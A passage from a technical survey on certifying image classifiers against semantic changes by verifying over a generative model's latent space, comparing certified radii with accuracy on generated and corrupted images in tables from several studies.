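Wu and colleagues first enclose each curve between two straight lines. If the verifier finds an apparent error, they check whether the real network makes it. Suppose the error requires a sigmoid to output 0.6 for an input of 0, where its true value is 0.5. They add a bound with two straight pieces that passes through 0.5 at 0 and rules out 0.6, then run the verifier again. This avoids describing every curve in detail when only a few matter for the proof. For one pair of networks under shear, the average certified radius rose from 0.104 with simple bounds to 0.139 with branch and bound and 0.157 with these refinements.

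Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the final curve with a function built from ReLUs. They also verify only one latent direction at a time. For a fixed number of layers, verifying along a line takes time polynomial in the network's width, whereas verifying a whole region exactly can take exponential time. However, separate certificates for rotation and thickness do not cover a digit that is both rotated and thicker.

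In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) extended proofs through three networks, one that compresses data for radio transmission, one that reconstructs it and one that uses the result. They proved 44% of 600 robustness properties, and systems with fewer latent variables were easier to verify. The classifiers that Wu and colleagues verified were still much smaller than common designs such as ResNet.

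### Accuracy on the generator's own images and on others

Where its assumptions hold, a latent certificate gives a guarantee for generated test inputs that pixel certificates cannot. Suppose a generator produces digits from scratch, and a verifier certifies that the classifier gives the intended answer throughout regions of the latent space that contain 90% of random draws. If 2% of all draws show the wrong digit, the classifier must be right on at least 88% of random samples, whether or not the samples are close to real images.

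The radii certified so far are probably far too small for this. A single latent variable drawn from a standard normal distribution falls within 0.1 of zero only 8% of the time, and ten such variables almost never all do. Wong and Kolter found that half of their corrupted photographs corresponded to latent vectors of size 3.9 or less, and a quarter to vectors larger than 10.2. The largest radius Wu and colleagues used in the tests above was 0.5, although their generators were different, so the scales may differ.

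Certificates could still be a useful sign of accuracy beyond the certified range. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of training the same digit classifier, using the same shear generator for all four. The figures are percentages, and those for certificates cover the first 500 test digits that each network classified correctly.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on generated images | Certified, radius 0.05 | Certified, radius 0.1 |
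|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8 | 78.7 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| Adversarial | 97.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 73.8 |
| With examples of the expected change | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 86.6 |

Invariant risk minimisation is meant to make a network rely on features that work across several sources of data. At radius 0.05, ranking the four networks by certificates gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy on generated images. Clean accuracy does not predict accuracy on generated images, since the network with the highest clean accuracy is the least accurate on them. At radius 0.1, the rankings by certificates and by accuracy on generated images no longer match. The network trained with invariant risk minimisation has by far the fewest certificates but is seven points more accurate on generated images than the standard one. Four networks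 are too few to establish a correlation, and the best one had been trained on the kind of change used in the test.

The certificates and the accuracy figures come from the same generator, so this comparison does not test whether such certificates predict accuracy on images from a different generator. Wong and Kolter provide indirect evidence, though they measured robustness by attacking the latent variables, not by computing certificates. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on 12 corruptions and tested them on three others from the same broad families. All figures are accuracies in percent.

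| Training | Clean | Corruptions used in training | Other corruptions | Latent attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted photographs | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random generator samples | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Latent attacks | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

Training on the generator's images clearly helped with the other corruptions. Training on latent attacks instead of random samples made the network 12 points more robust to such attacks, but only 0.3 points more accurate on the other corruptions. In a second experiment, networks identified materials in photographs of rooms under different lighting. Under the strongest attack using the generator, training on latent attacks gave 35.4% accuracy, against 27.1% for training on real changes of lighting. But it gave lower accuracy on real images with ordinary changes of lighting,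 41.7% against 45.2%.

Researchers have since applied latent verification to driving. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides a generator's latent space into regions and verifies a steering network over each whole region, including under changes in brightness and motion blur. It assumes that these changes do not alter the correct action. A guarantee for plain samples would also require certifying whole regions, but the proof would apply only to the generator that defines them.
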